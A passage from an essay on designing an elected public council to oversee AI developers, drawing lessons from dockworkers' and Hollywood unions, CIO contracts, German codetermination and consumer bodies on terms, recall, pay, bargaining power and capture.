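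The union also has members in warehouses, hotels, canneries and a bookshop. These members elected the same president under the same rules as the dockworkers, but their turnout was always lower and fell to about 20% in the contested elections after 1991. This is some of the best evidence that rules on pay and recall do not by themselves make people take part. Levi and colleagues attribute the difference to the dockworkers' history of dangerous work in gangs and to the hiring hall, where they met before shifts and talked politics. The other members may also have felt that the presidency belonged to the dockworkers. Bridges agreed that it should, and told the 1971 convention that someone from the Hawaiian pineapple industry would lack the militancy to win a strike.

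More recent figures suggest that turnout on the docks has fallen too. *ILWU members elect new leadership team* (2024), in the union's newspaper, The Dispatcher, gives the votes by local. In the contested race for mainland vice-president, members in the four West Coast regions cast about 3,850 votes, including some from members who don't work on the docks. Employers there had more than 16,000 registered longshore workers, clerks and foremen in December 2024, according to the Pacific Maritime Association, which represents the employers. Some registered workers can't vote for officers, but nearly half would have to be ineligible for turnout to have reached 45%. Members of the Hawaii local, which represents about 16,000 workers, cast only 754 votes in the same race.

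Levi and colleagues had already seen signs that meeting attendance was falling. Containers had reduced the number of dockworkers and the need for teamwork, and members with cars, mobile phones and comfortable homes relied less on the union hall. An AI council whose constituents have never had a hall should expect turnout closer to Hawaii's than to the docks' in 1977.

### Overruling Harry Bridges

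Bridges led the union for 40 years, but members twice overruled him on matters he cared about. The first dispute was over the World Federation of Trade Unions, a left-wing international body in which he held a post and which he defended in editorials in the union's newspaper from 1947 to 1950. Members and local officers sent letters and resolutions against it, and the San Francisco local demanded that he resign if he would not withdraw. In August 1950, a meeting of elected delegates voted 63 to 9 to leave the federation.

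The second dispute was about work. Bridges thought shipping containers were inevitable and had negotiated two agreements that let employers introduce them. In 1971 the members, who had the final say, rejected the employers' next offer and went on strike against his advice. He supported them once they had decided. His advice may have been right, since the strike lasted 134 days and failed to win the terms they wanted.

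Members had little chance to vote against Bridges himself. He faced an opponent in only two of his nineteen elections, in 1941 and 1949, and won both easily. The union would have failed Strauss's behavioural test for most of those years. Levi and colleagues concede that its long-serving leaders came dangerously close to at least the appearance of oligarchy. They still count it as democratic because members could defeat the leaders on policy, and self-governing locals could criticise the president without his permission. The 1950 case is weaker evidence than it seems, because delegates voted rather than the members, and the union was under heavy outside pressure to break with Communist organisations.

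Someone judging an AI council whose chair runs unopposed could check whether she has lost any important votes. If she has lost none in five years, either she is very good at anticipating what people want or nobody has the power to overrule her.

Bridges finally left office under an age limit he had promoted. He first proposed compulsory retirement for national officers in 1971 and got it through the 1975 convention with help from the Hawaii local, which had often opposed him. Supporters argued that it would let younger members learn to lead. But some delegates suspected that Bridges and the Hawaii local wanted to improve their own candidates' chances, and one biographer thought Bridges's real aim was to stop the union's secretary, Louis Goldblatt, from succeeding him. The dockworkers' candidate, James Herman, won the 1977 election with about three-quarters of the vote.

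A term limit can be used against a particular rival. A council can reduce this risk by putting its limits in the charter before anyone holds office, and by delaying any later change until everyone who voted on it has left office.

After Herman, the presidency changed hands more often. The Pacific Maritime Association's *2024 PMA Annual Report* lists two presidents between 1937 and 1991, and six since. But contested elections have not become routine. Convention delegates nominate the candidates, and in 2024 they nominated only Bobby Olvera for president. The election for mainland vice-president was contested, and the winner received 3,202 votes to 2,725.

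Many people who work on the docks have no vote. New workers start as casuals, who take whatever work is left over. There were thousands of them on the West Coast in 2024. Casuals later join the B-list, whose members can vote on contracts but not for officers, and then become full members. The rules make leaders answer to full members but give those leaders no reason to listen to a casual who wants a fairer share of the shifts. A council would create a similar group if it made people register for two years before they could vote.

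### What leaders take in return

*In the Interest of Others* (Ahlquist and Levi, 2013) compares the ILWU and a similar Australian dockworkers' union with the Teamsters and the International Longshoremen's Association, the East Coast union from which the ILWU had split. Ahlquist and Levi argue that leaders who win good contracts can charge members a kind of "rent". Leaders of the Teamsters and the East Coast union took it as money, through high salaries or tolerance of corruption, while leaders of the ILWU and the Australian union took it as support for their political causes, as when members refused to load scrap iron for Japan in the 1930s.

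The Teamsters' constitution of the 1950s, which Cohany and Phillips quote, contains an example of the first kind. It let the president travel at home or abroad to conserve his health and take "periodic rests", and had the union pay all his expenses and his wife's.

Ahlquist and Levi argue that members go along with political demands only while they get the benefits they joined for, believe their leaders are accountable, and see enough other members going along too. Founders matter a great deal because they write the first rules on pay and elections and create expectations that later leaders inherit.

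In his review of John S. Ahlquist and Margaret Levi's *In the Interest of Others*, the historian Cole (2014) objects that much of the ILWU's activism began with ordinary members. He points to an eleven-day boycott of South African cargo in 1984, which a committee of San Francisco members had spent years preparing, and to the one-day shutdown of West Coast ports in 2008 against the war in Iraq. If he is right, the leaders were often following the members, so the members' support for this activism was not a reward to the leaders. That would make the union more democratic than the book suggests.

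Four unions are also too few to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the people who wrote them. Bridges and his allies might have lived modestly and listened to members under almost any constitution. But the comparison gives a founder good reason to set pay before the first election, because any later cut will need the consent of the people whose pay would fall.

Modest pay may not fully protect a council from being taken over by a few people. A chair who earns no more than a teacher could still use the council's name to campaign for a cause its constituents never chose. Any public position she takes on the council's behalf should therefore require a members' vote, and constituents should be able to demand a wider vote by petition.

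### How long members should serve

Short terms make it hard for members to become entrenched, but also leave them inexperienced. Suppose a council has 24 members who serve 18-month terms, with a third replaced every six months. Just after each change, eight members have no experience, eight have six months and eight have a year, for an average of six months. If the council meets two days a month, the average member has attended only 12 days of meetings, while a full-time director in her fourth year has worked several hundred days.

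Longer terms narrow the gap but bring in fewer people. The table assumes that a third of the seats change each time and nobody serves twice.

| Length of term | Average experience just after a change | New members per year |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 6 months | 16 |
| 3 years | 12 months | 8 |
| 6 years | 24 months | 4 |

The lost experience matters most when somebody makes a claim about the past. A developer's engineer might tell the council that the company tried a stricter rule on medical advice two years ago and users hated it. Under 18-month terms, no current member was serving then. The director was, so the members will probably ask her and rely on her memory of the trial.

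Three-year terms, renewable once, look like a better compromise. Nobody would serve more than six years, and if half of those who finish a first term win a second, members' average experience just after new members join would rise to about two years. Departing members could stay on as paid, non-voting advisers for their successors' first two meetings. They should leave a written record of what the developer promised and which arguments failed.

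San Francisco's rule of two years on and one year off lets a good officer come back with her experience. It also returns her to ordinary work, where she can find out what people think of her decisions. But two allies could alternate in the same post for decades. A council that copies the rule should add a lifetime limit, such as six years.

The director's fixed term matters as much as any limit on the members, because rotating the executive of the British railwaymen's union did little to weaken its general secretary.

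### Recall when the constituency is huge

Cohany and Phillips found that 93 of the 111 union constitutions had a procedure, which they call impeachment, for trying officers accused of misconduct. In 74 of those, the executive board or a similar body made the decision, so an officer whose allies controlled that body had little to fear. Only 26 constitutions provided for recall, which lets members remove an officer for any reason, including a bad decision that broke no rule.

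The detailed rules could make recall nearly impossible. Six unions required signatures from a fixed share of members, ranging from 15% to 30%. The Operating Engineers also required 55% of all members to take part in the vote and a majority of all members, including those who didn't vote, to support removal. Under those rules, even a unanimous vote would have failed at the longshore members' usual turnout of 45%.

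The ILWU's threshold of 15% is at the low end, and it would work for a body of 20,000 members. Opponents would need 3,000 signatures, which 60 volunteers could collect by getting 50 each. For a body that speaks for 250 million people, they would need 37.5 million, or 625,000 a day for 60 days. Even a threshold of 0.1% would require 250,000 signatures, and perhaps only a well-funded lobby or the developer itself could collect that many. The developer could then use recall to remove its strongest critic.

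A jury chosen by lottery could decide instead. The Woodworkers union had a procedure that suggests how to begin. Once 5% of members had asked for a recall, the union itself had to send the petition to every local, and it held a vote if 20% signed within 40 days. The opponents did not have to reach everybody themselves. For a very large constituency, the procedure might have three stages:

1. Any 5,000 constituents, or six council members, file a complaint of up to 1,000 words. The accused officer has 30 days to write a reply of the same length, as in the Fire Fighters' union.
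2. The outside election company sends both statements to a random sample of 2,000 constituents and asks whether the case deserves a hearing.
3. If enough of them say yes, a second lottery chooses a jury, which questions both sides for two days and votes by secret ballot.

Copying the 15% threshold into the second stage would be a mistake, because signing a petition usually takes some trouble, while someone answering a survey may tick "yes" against any politician's name. The company could ask a separate sample the same question about a member who has attracted no complaints. If 18% want a hearing for her and 21% want one for the accused officer, the complaint has added only 3 percentage points of support. A gap of 15 points between the two results would be a more sensible trigger.

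The jury needs to be large, because a small one is more likely to differ from the public by chance when a case is close. If 55% of the public would vote to remove an officer after hearing the evidence, a random jury of 101 would reach that verdict about 84% of the time, and a jury of 501 about 99%. At $300 a day for each juror, the larger jury would cost about $300,000, or 5% of a $6 million annual budget. That is affordable occasionally, so the charter could allow one hearing per officer per year.

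The jurors would be volunteers, so distrustful people might stay away, as they might from any volunteer group. No union has tested a recall jury on this scale, so a council should try one on an invented complaint before it needs one for a real officer.

Recall also suits some posts better than others. The three stages could easily take four months, and a member on an 18-month term might be close to leaving by then. One bad member out of 24 can also do only limited damage. Recall is more useful for a chair with two years left, and the voters should choose her successor.

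Easy recall could make officers timid. Suppose a chair backs a rule that stops a model from flattering its users, and millions of users dislike the change. A jury that hears her reasons may be more patient than angry voters in a mass vote that first week. But if juries removed three chairs in a row for unpopular votes, the fourth would probably avoid casting such votes.

### Who can afford to serve

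A dockworkers' union can match officers' pay to members' pay more easily than a council for the general public can, because the council's constituents include both cleaners and surgeons. If a full-time chair earned $60,000, a surgeon would take a large pay cut to serve and would lose no income by leaving. A cleaner on $35,000 would get a large rise and have a strong reason to keep the post. Paying the chair $35,000 would remove that reason, but then hardly anyone with a mortgage and a better-paid job could take the post unless they had savings.

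Low pay does even more harm to part-time members. A consultant can take two days off each month without losing income, while a care worker may lose two shifts and have to pay someone to look after her children. An unpaid council would tend to fill with people who are retired, wealthy or sent by an employer who may expect something in return.

Paying members properly would take a small share of the council's budget. Paying 24 members $300 a day for 24 days of meetings a year would cost $172,800. Paying them for as many days of preparation would double that to $345,600, still less than 6% of a $6 million budget. The council should also pay for childcare and travel. A flat rate is better than replacing lost earnings, which would mean paying a surgeon several times as much as a care worker for the same vote.

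Decent pay gives some members a reason to stay, so term limits have to make them leave. The daily rate should follow average pay among constituents, and members should not be able to vote themselves a rise. The council should also avoid paying extra for chairing committees, because those fees can make a modestly paid post lucrative.

Full-time officers need a job to return to. The dockworkers had one because the work and their place in the union were still there when they lost office. A nurse who chairs a council for two years may find that her hospital has filled her post. The council could sign an agreement with her employer to keep the post open, or pay her for three months while she looks for another job. Otherwise, she may look for her next job while still in office, and the developer may be the employer with the most to offer.

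The charter could stop former officers from working for the developer for two years, as it does for the director. Publishing where people go when they leave would also be worthwhile. If six of the last eight chairs took jobs in the AI industry once the ban ended, the current chair may already be thinking about what the industry wants from her. The council should also ask people who turn down a seat why. If most of them are paid by the hour, the daily rate is probably too low.

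## Giving the body bargaining power

A developer can ignore everything a council recommends, even if the council pays its members decently, replaces them on time and lets constituents recall its chair. An employer who ignores a union may face a strike. A council likewise needs bargaining power, meaning a way to impose consequences on a developer that refuses its recommendations.

Some powerful union leaders believed that an organisation had to give up much of its internal democracy to bargain well. If they were right, many of the rules that protect a council's members from its leaders would also weaken the council when it bargains with the developer.

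### Whether democracy weakens a bargainer

Stepan-Norris and Zeitlin (2002), in *Rank-and-File Democracy and the “Class Struggle in Production”*, quote two of these leaders. John L. Lewis, president of the United Mine Workers of America, told its 1936 convention that the union could either be as effective as possible or give up some efficiency for "a little more academic freedom". Dave Beck, president of the Teamsters, asked why truck drivers and bottle washers should make big decisions about union policy when no corporation would allow it. Beck later went to prison for embezzlement and tax offences, which illustrates the risk members take when they leave everything to the president.

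There are better arguments for discipline than Beck's. A union has to make unpopular choices quickly, as well as hold together during a strike. Derek Bok and John Dunlop, two American labour scholars, wrote in 1970 that members had suffered far more from unimaginative administration than from corruption or a lack of democracy. Negotiators also need secrecy. Suppose a council wants a developer to ban romantic role-play with teenagers, but would settle for strict age checks. If members reveal this at a public meeting, the developer will offer only age checks.

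Strauss lists several ways democracy can strengthen a union. Leaders who face elections are more likely to know what members want, and members who feel the union is theirs are more willing to make sacrifices during a strike. Members with no orderly way to complain may stop caring, walk out without permission or vote down the contract their leaders have just negotiated. Levi and colleagues argue that bargaining and democracy supported each other in the longshore union. The writer Dave Kamper is more sceptical. ZNetwork's *No Union Democracy, No Union Revitalization* quotes his view that "democracy is a value, not a strategy".

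### The contracts of the CIO unions

The best statistical evidence comes from the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a federation of American unions that organised whole industries instead of single crafts. Stepan-Norris and Zeitlin (1995), in *Union Democracy, Radical Leadership, and the Hegemony of Capital*, studied a sample of contracts that CIO unions won between 1938 and 1955.

They classified the unions as highly democratic, moderately democratic or oligarchical, and compared those that stayed in one category. They also recorded whether each union had organised factions, sporadic factions or none. They then assessed whether the contract terms were "pro-labor", which mainly concerned control over work, not pay. In These Times' *All You Fascists Bound to Lose*, which discusses their later book on the same unions, gives two examples of such control: keeping the right to strike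 and developing a system of shop stewards. Two contracts could therefore set the same wage but differ sharply if one banned all strikes until it expired and the other let members strike over an unsettled grievance.

The highly democratic unions were more likely to win pro-labor contracts than the moderately democratic or oligarchical ones. Unions with organised factions were far more likely to win them than unions with sporadic factions or none. If internal opposition seriously weakened unions in bargaining, we would expect the opposite results.

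A third cause could explain both the democracy and the contracts, and the most obvious candidate is Communist leadership. Communists led many of the more democratic CIO unions and cared a great deal about control of the workplace. Stepan-Norris and Zeitlin found that the pattern held both among unions in the Communist camp and among the rest. They also ran a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. A democratic constitution and organised factions each had a separate effect. So did Communist leadership, although that result fell slightly short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

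Other causes are harder to rule out. Workers who had built their union from below, against fierce resistance, might have insisted on both a democratic constitution and a tough contract. Or good contracts might have come first and made leaders more tolerant of opposition. Contracts from the same union are also not independent evidence about the effect of its constitution, so 20 contracts from one union are much weaker evidence than 20 contracts from 20 unions.

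Winning more control over work also doesn't mean winning higher pay. In France, where unions with very different ideologies compete in workplace elections, Pecheu (2024) found that low-wage workers and less productive workplaces were more likely to have radical unions. Even after adjusting for these differences, radical unions were associated with lower wages and cooperative ones with higher wages, mostly for white-collar workers. Radicalism isn't the same as democracy, but these results show how much a union's record depends on which workers and employers it started with, and on which gains a researcher counts.

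The CIO study is therefore good evidence against the claim that democracy generally ruins a union's bargaining, but weaker evidence that a more democratic constitution would have won any particular union a better contract. It covers only organisations that could strike, so it can't show that democracy would give power to a council that has none.

Allowing criticism may even help the leaders. In *Left Out*, an activist's review of Stepan-Norris and Zeitlin's book, Swanson (2004) recalls that the *United Mine Workers Journal* began to print debates and hostile letters in the 1970s. According to its former managing editor, more members began to read it and the union's top leaders became more popular.

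A council can keep most of the advantages of both discipline and democracy by separating the stages of a negotiation. Members would debate and vote on their aims in public. Five negotiators, including at least one from an opposition group, would then bargain in private and deposit a sealed note of the least they would accept. The full council would vote on the result within two weeks. The note would then become public, so everyone could see whether the negotiators had settled for less than their own minimum.

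### What the actors and writers won

Hollywood's writers and actors went through similar stages in 2023, with strikes in the middle. The writers stopped work for 148 days from May and the actors for 118 days from July, which shut down most American film and television production. According to Farrell's *There's a model for democratizing AI*, the studios had expected to divide well-paid union members from poorer ones and were startled when they couldn't.

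The writers' contract stopped studios from requiring writers to use AI. It also stopped them from treating AI output as source material, which could have reduced writers' pay and credit. Studios also had to tell writers when any material they gave them was AI-generated. The actors won control over digital replicas, which are AI copies of a performer's face or voice. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) explains that the employer owns the replica but can't use it without the performer's consent and, in most cases, further payment.

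Both unions negotiated again in 2026, and neither went on strike.

| | Actors | Writers |
|---|---|---|
| AI terms kept or extended | Studios need an "articulable business reason" to scan a performer, and can't use replicas to replace strikers | All the 2023 protections remain |
| Main new subject | "Synthetic" performers, which AI creates without copying any one person | Licences that let AI companies train on writers' scripts |
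| What the studio must do | Notify the union, bargain, and show "significant additional value" over a human or a replica | Notify the union in writing, and discuss the licence and any payment if asked |
| What happens if they disagree | An arbitrator can award damages above what a human would have earned | The new terms provide for discussion, with no guaranteed payment |

The actors' terms are stronger than they first appear because they can delay a production. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the studios rejected a "Tilly Tax", named after the synthetic actress Tilly Norwood, which would have made producers pay the union what a human performer would have earned. But the union's chief negotiator expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, and a producer who has booked a studio and a crew can't easily wait that long. The contract also leaves "significant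 additional value" undefined, which may deter producers too, since they can't predict what an arbitrator will decide.

TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* describes a ban on using replicas to replace strikers. The ban protects the union's bargaining power, because a strike would cost a studio much less if it could finish a film with copies of its absent cast.

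The writers' new terms are closer to a duty to reply. According to the summary by the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union can find out about a licence and ask for money, but the studio can apparently listen and refuse. Both contracts last four years instead of the usual three. That gives members stability, but they can't reopen the main terms until 2030, when AI may have transformed the work.

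Members voted very differently after the strikes than they did in the quieter talks of 2026.

| Vote | Ballots cast | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, 2023 | About 9,000 | 99% |
| Writers, 2026 | 4,738 of more than 11,000 members | 90.38% |
| Actors, 2023 | 38.15% of eligible members | 78.33% |
| Actors, 2026 | 19.25% of eligible members | 91.42% |

The writers' turnout figures come from Screen Daily, and SAG-AFTRA published the actors' 2023 result. Fortune (2023) reported that AI was the main reason for dissent in that vote. The 2026 actors' contract won a larger share of the vote than the 2023 one, but its supporters made up only about 18% of eligible members, compared with 30% in 2023. Opponents fell from about 8% of eligible members to under 2%. Many members who disliked the 2026 deal may not have voted because nobody expected it to fail.

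The actors won concessions in 2023 despite their split, but most of their disagreement became public after the studios had signed. The case is therefore weak evidence that a union can argue publicly during a strike without harm. It does support letting members vote on the finished deal, because the negotiators knew all along that they would have to defend the deal to them.

### Works councils and board seats

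German employees in any workplace with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council, which the employer has to fund. The council can't call a strike, but the employer legally needs its agreement on certain matters, including technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision.

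A 2021 law made these rights easier to use for AI. A works council that has to assess an AI system can now bring in an expert at the company's expense without first proving that it needs one. Works councils have used their rights to negotiate general agreements on AI, for instance at IBM in Germany. But courts can read the rights narrowly. In 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts. The company couldn't see what staff typed, so the works council's right over monitoring technology didn't apply.

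Employees of larger German companies also elect members of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. They elect a third of its members in most companies with more than 500 employees, and half in those with more than 2,000. Where employees elect half, the shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* proposes extending this model by giving a council of experts and members of the public a seat on an AI company's board. It describes worker representation in Germany as a great success, but the research supports a more modest claim. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a 1994 reform that ended the one-third requirement for newly incorporated German stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees, while slightly older ones still had to meet it. The older companies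 made a good comparison group because they differed from the newer ones mainly in when they had incorporated.

Companies with worker directors invested more in buildings and equipment, contrary to the common fear that owners stop investing when workers gain power. They also outsourced less. But they didn't pay similar workers more, and the effect on profits was unclear. Directors with a third of the votes can get information and a hearing, but the other directors can still outvote them.

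*What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Schoefer and Shakked Noy, 2022) reviews the wider European evidence on works councils and board seats. It finds that they mostly had either no effect or small positive effects on workers and companies. One of its explanations is that the laws give workers little real authority. Another is that these countries already had strong informal cooperation, so the laws had less to add. If the second explanation is right, an AI council might achieve more, because the public has hardly any informal influence over developers.

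Simply comparing companies that have worker directors with those that don't can mislead. In Norway, employees earn more in companies with worker directors, but Christine Blandhol and colleagues found in 2020 that this was because those companies were larger and more likely to have a union.

A single director for the public would also have to keep many of the company's secrets and act in the company's interest. The council's director might learn in May that the developer planned to relax a rule on medical advice, but be unable to tell the council until the change became public in July. Board seats are most useful for finding things out early, so the council would need an agreement on what its director could report. Without that agreement, it would be better off with a right to see the developer's records, which its members could use openly.

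*Shared Code* also suggests a golden share, which gives an outside organisation the power to stop a company from violating its mission in specified ways. A council could hold a share that let it block only one change, such as repealing the developer's duty to reply. This would protect the council's existing powers without giving it a say in everyday business.

### What could stand in for a strike

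Of these three sources of power, the strike is the hardest to transfer to a body for the general public. Users can cancel their subscriptions, but they would have to find one another first, and a rival's model may behave no better. A developer's staff have far more leverage. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. He returned within days. But the staff used this leverage against a non-profit board whose duty was to humanity, and many of them held a financial stake in the company. *Shared Code* warns that employees can't always be relied on to act in the public interest, particularly when a few of them stand to make a lot of money.

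The legal rights of works councils would transfer more easily to a body that represents the public, because they depend on a statute and an arbitrator rather than on strikes. Parliaments can also give the public other ways to make it harder for developers to refuse the body's demands.

| Source of power | What the developer risks by refusing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's backing | An investigation or an order | A new government may tell the regulator to lose interest |
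| Purchasing conditions | Contracts with hospitals, schools or cities | Buyers may drop the conditions to save money |
| Licence requirement | A delayed release, or none | It can also delay improvements, and courts may limit it |
| User boycott | Subscriptions | Users drift back, and free users have little to withhold |

British law already lets some consumer groups require a response from regulators, though the groups can't order companies to change. A designated group can make a "super-complaint" about a market that it thinks is harming consumers, and the regulator must publish a response within 90 days. In 2018 the charity Citizens Advice complained that companies were charging loyal customers more than new ones. The competition regulator largely agreed, and since 2022 British insurers have not been allowed to quote renewing home and motor customers more than they would quote new ones.

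An elected body can play a similar part. Illinois created the Citizens Utility Board in 1983 to argue for households when the state sets gas and electricity prices. People join by making a small donation, and the members elect its directors. The board's power comes from its right to take part, with evidence and lawyers, in the proceedings where a company needs approval to raise prices. An AI council with no such proceeding to join would have much less bargaining power, even with as many members.

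Purchasing conditions can work without new legislation. American farmworkers have no right to bargain under the main federal labour law, so the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a group of Florida tomato pickers, pressured the companies that bought the tomatoes. It boycotted the restaurant chain Taco Bell from 2001 until the company signed an agreement in 2005. Under the Fair Food Program that followed, large buyers such as McDonald's and Walmart pay a small premium and stop buying from growers removed from the program for breaking its rules. Inspectors visit the farms, and workers can complain to a hotline.

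A council could ask public buyers to buy only models that follow its rules. Suppose 300 hospitals each spend $2 million a year with one developer, and all agree to this for the council's rules on medical advice. Their combined $600 million is only 1.5% of the revenue of a developer that takes in $40 billion a year, but it could be most of the revenue of its medical division, whose managers would then want an agreement. The hospitals would have much less influence over how the company's chatbot talks to teenagers. They would also need to be able to switch developers, because a buyer that has built all its software around one model can't credibly threaten to leave.

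A licence requirement is the most powerful of the substitutes. For example, a law could require a developer to get approval before releasing a model for use by children, and the regulator could refuse to open an application until the developer had answered the council's recommendations. As with the actors' arbitration, even a 30-day delay would matter to a company racing a rival. The law should exempt urgent repairs, or the council could delay a fix for a model that was harming people. In the United States, the law should also avoid dictating what models may say about politics, because courts might well find that this violates the First Amendment.

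A new council probably can't get all of these at once. It could start with public buyers, who can act through their contracts, and collect evidence of what happens when a developer refuses its recommendations. If refusals are frequent and harm the public, the council will have a better case for asking a legislature for more power.

### Power attracts capture

Giving a council the power to impose costs on a developer also makes the council more worth controlling. Suppose it wants to ban advertisements that look like ordinary answers, which would cost the developer $200 million a year. If the council can only advise, and public pressure makes the developer follow such advice one time in 20, the recommendation costs an average of $10 million a year. A binding vote would cost the full $200 million. It would then be worth the developer's while to spend a few million dollars on friendly candidates,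 which could be more than the council's whole $6 million budget.

The people who would benefit from the ban have much less reason to spend money on it. If 100 million users shared the same $200 million gain, each would get $2, and hardly anyone would follow a council election for that. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large one whose members each have little at stake.

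Keeping the council weak would not solve the problem. Few people would watch a weak council, so anyone who wanted its endorsement could easily take it over, as employers did when they used company unions to keep real ones out. More power can also give constituents a reason to take part. Turnout among actors was twice as high in 2023, when they had just fought over their future, as in 2026. More dockworkers also voted in tense periods. But both groups had their livelihoods at stake, and most chatbot users don't.

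The council should therefore gain its powers in stages, as it shows that its constituents can control it. It might begin with a right to replies from the developer, and gain binding votes on defaults after two elections in which most seats were contested and challengers could reach the voters. An outside panel should decide whether the council has met these conditions, because the developer would have a reason to keep saying it hadn't.

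Decisions that would cost a company a great deal could also require approval from a jury drawn by lottery from the constituency a week before it meets. A lobbyist could spend years befriending 24 council members, but would have only a week to find the jurors. The jury should only be able to approve a proposal or send it back, so that the staff who brief it can't use it to write new rules.

Rival developers may want to control the council too. If its rules bind only one company, the others will gain from making the rules as strict as possible. A rule that applies to every developer in the market removes this incentive, although the largest companies may still favour requirements that smaller ones can't afford. Governments may be more interested in how models describe ministers than in costs.

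Spending on the council's elections is a useful indicator of attempts to take it over. If candidates spent $50,000 in total before the council gained binding votes and $3 million afterwards, somebody evidently expects to gain from the extra spending. It would be worse if candidates' published accounts showed almost no increase while the winners began to share the same professional campaign staff, because that would suggest the spending was hidden.

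### Gains at other people's expense

An organised group can also use its power as its members wish and still harm people outside it. The actors' contract, for example, commits studios to using union performers "overwhelmingly". That protects people whose work AI might replace, but it could also make some films more expensive and leave less work for performers who haven't managed to join the union.

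The conflict could be sharper on an AI council. Suppose doctors organise well, win most of the seats on a council for medical AI, and negotiate a rule that the model must answer every question about symptoms by telling the user to see a doctor. Many of them would believe this was safer. The rule would also bring them patients, and someone who lived four hours from the nearest clinic would lose her only quick advice. The council would still pass a test of responsiveness to its constituents, because the doctors would have got what they asked for.

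Defenders of organised groups can point out that democratic ones often look beyond their own members. According to Swanson's review, Stepan-Norris and Zeitlin found that the more democratic CIO unions did more for the rights of women and racial minorities. The German evidence is less clear. Worker directors didn't raise wages at the owners' expense, but their companies outsourced less and employed somewhat more skilled workers, which may have helped existing employees and hurt cleaners or drivers at outside firms.

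Farrell answers that democracy consists largely of such conflicts, and that groups with opposing interests should have enough power to check each other. That works for doctors and insurers, who both have organisations, but much less well for patients who live far from a clinic and have never met one another. Excluding organised groups wouldn't help those patients either, because the developer, which has its own interests, would then decide alone.

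A better safeguard is to give outsiders a chance to object before a deal takes effect. The council would publish a short statement of who gains from the deal, who loses, and roughly how much. An outside polling company would then ask random samples of the council's constituents and of other people affected whether they approve of the deal. If 80% of the constituents approved and 70% of the others rejected it, the negotiators would have to try again or explain publicly why the outsiders should accept the loss. The doctors might still get a rule that sends people with chest pain to hospital, but they would have trouble defending one that sends everyone with a cold to a doctor.
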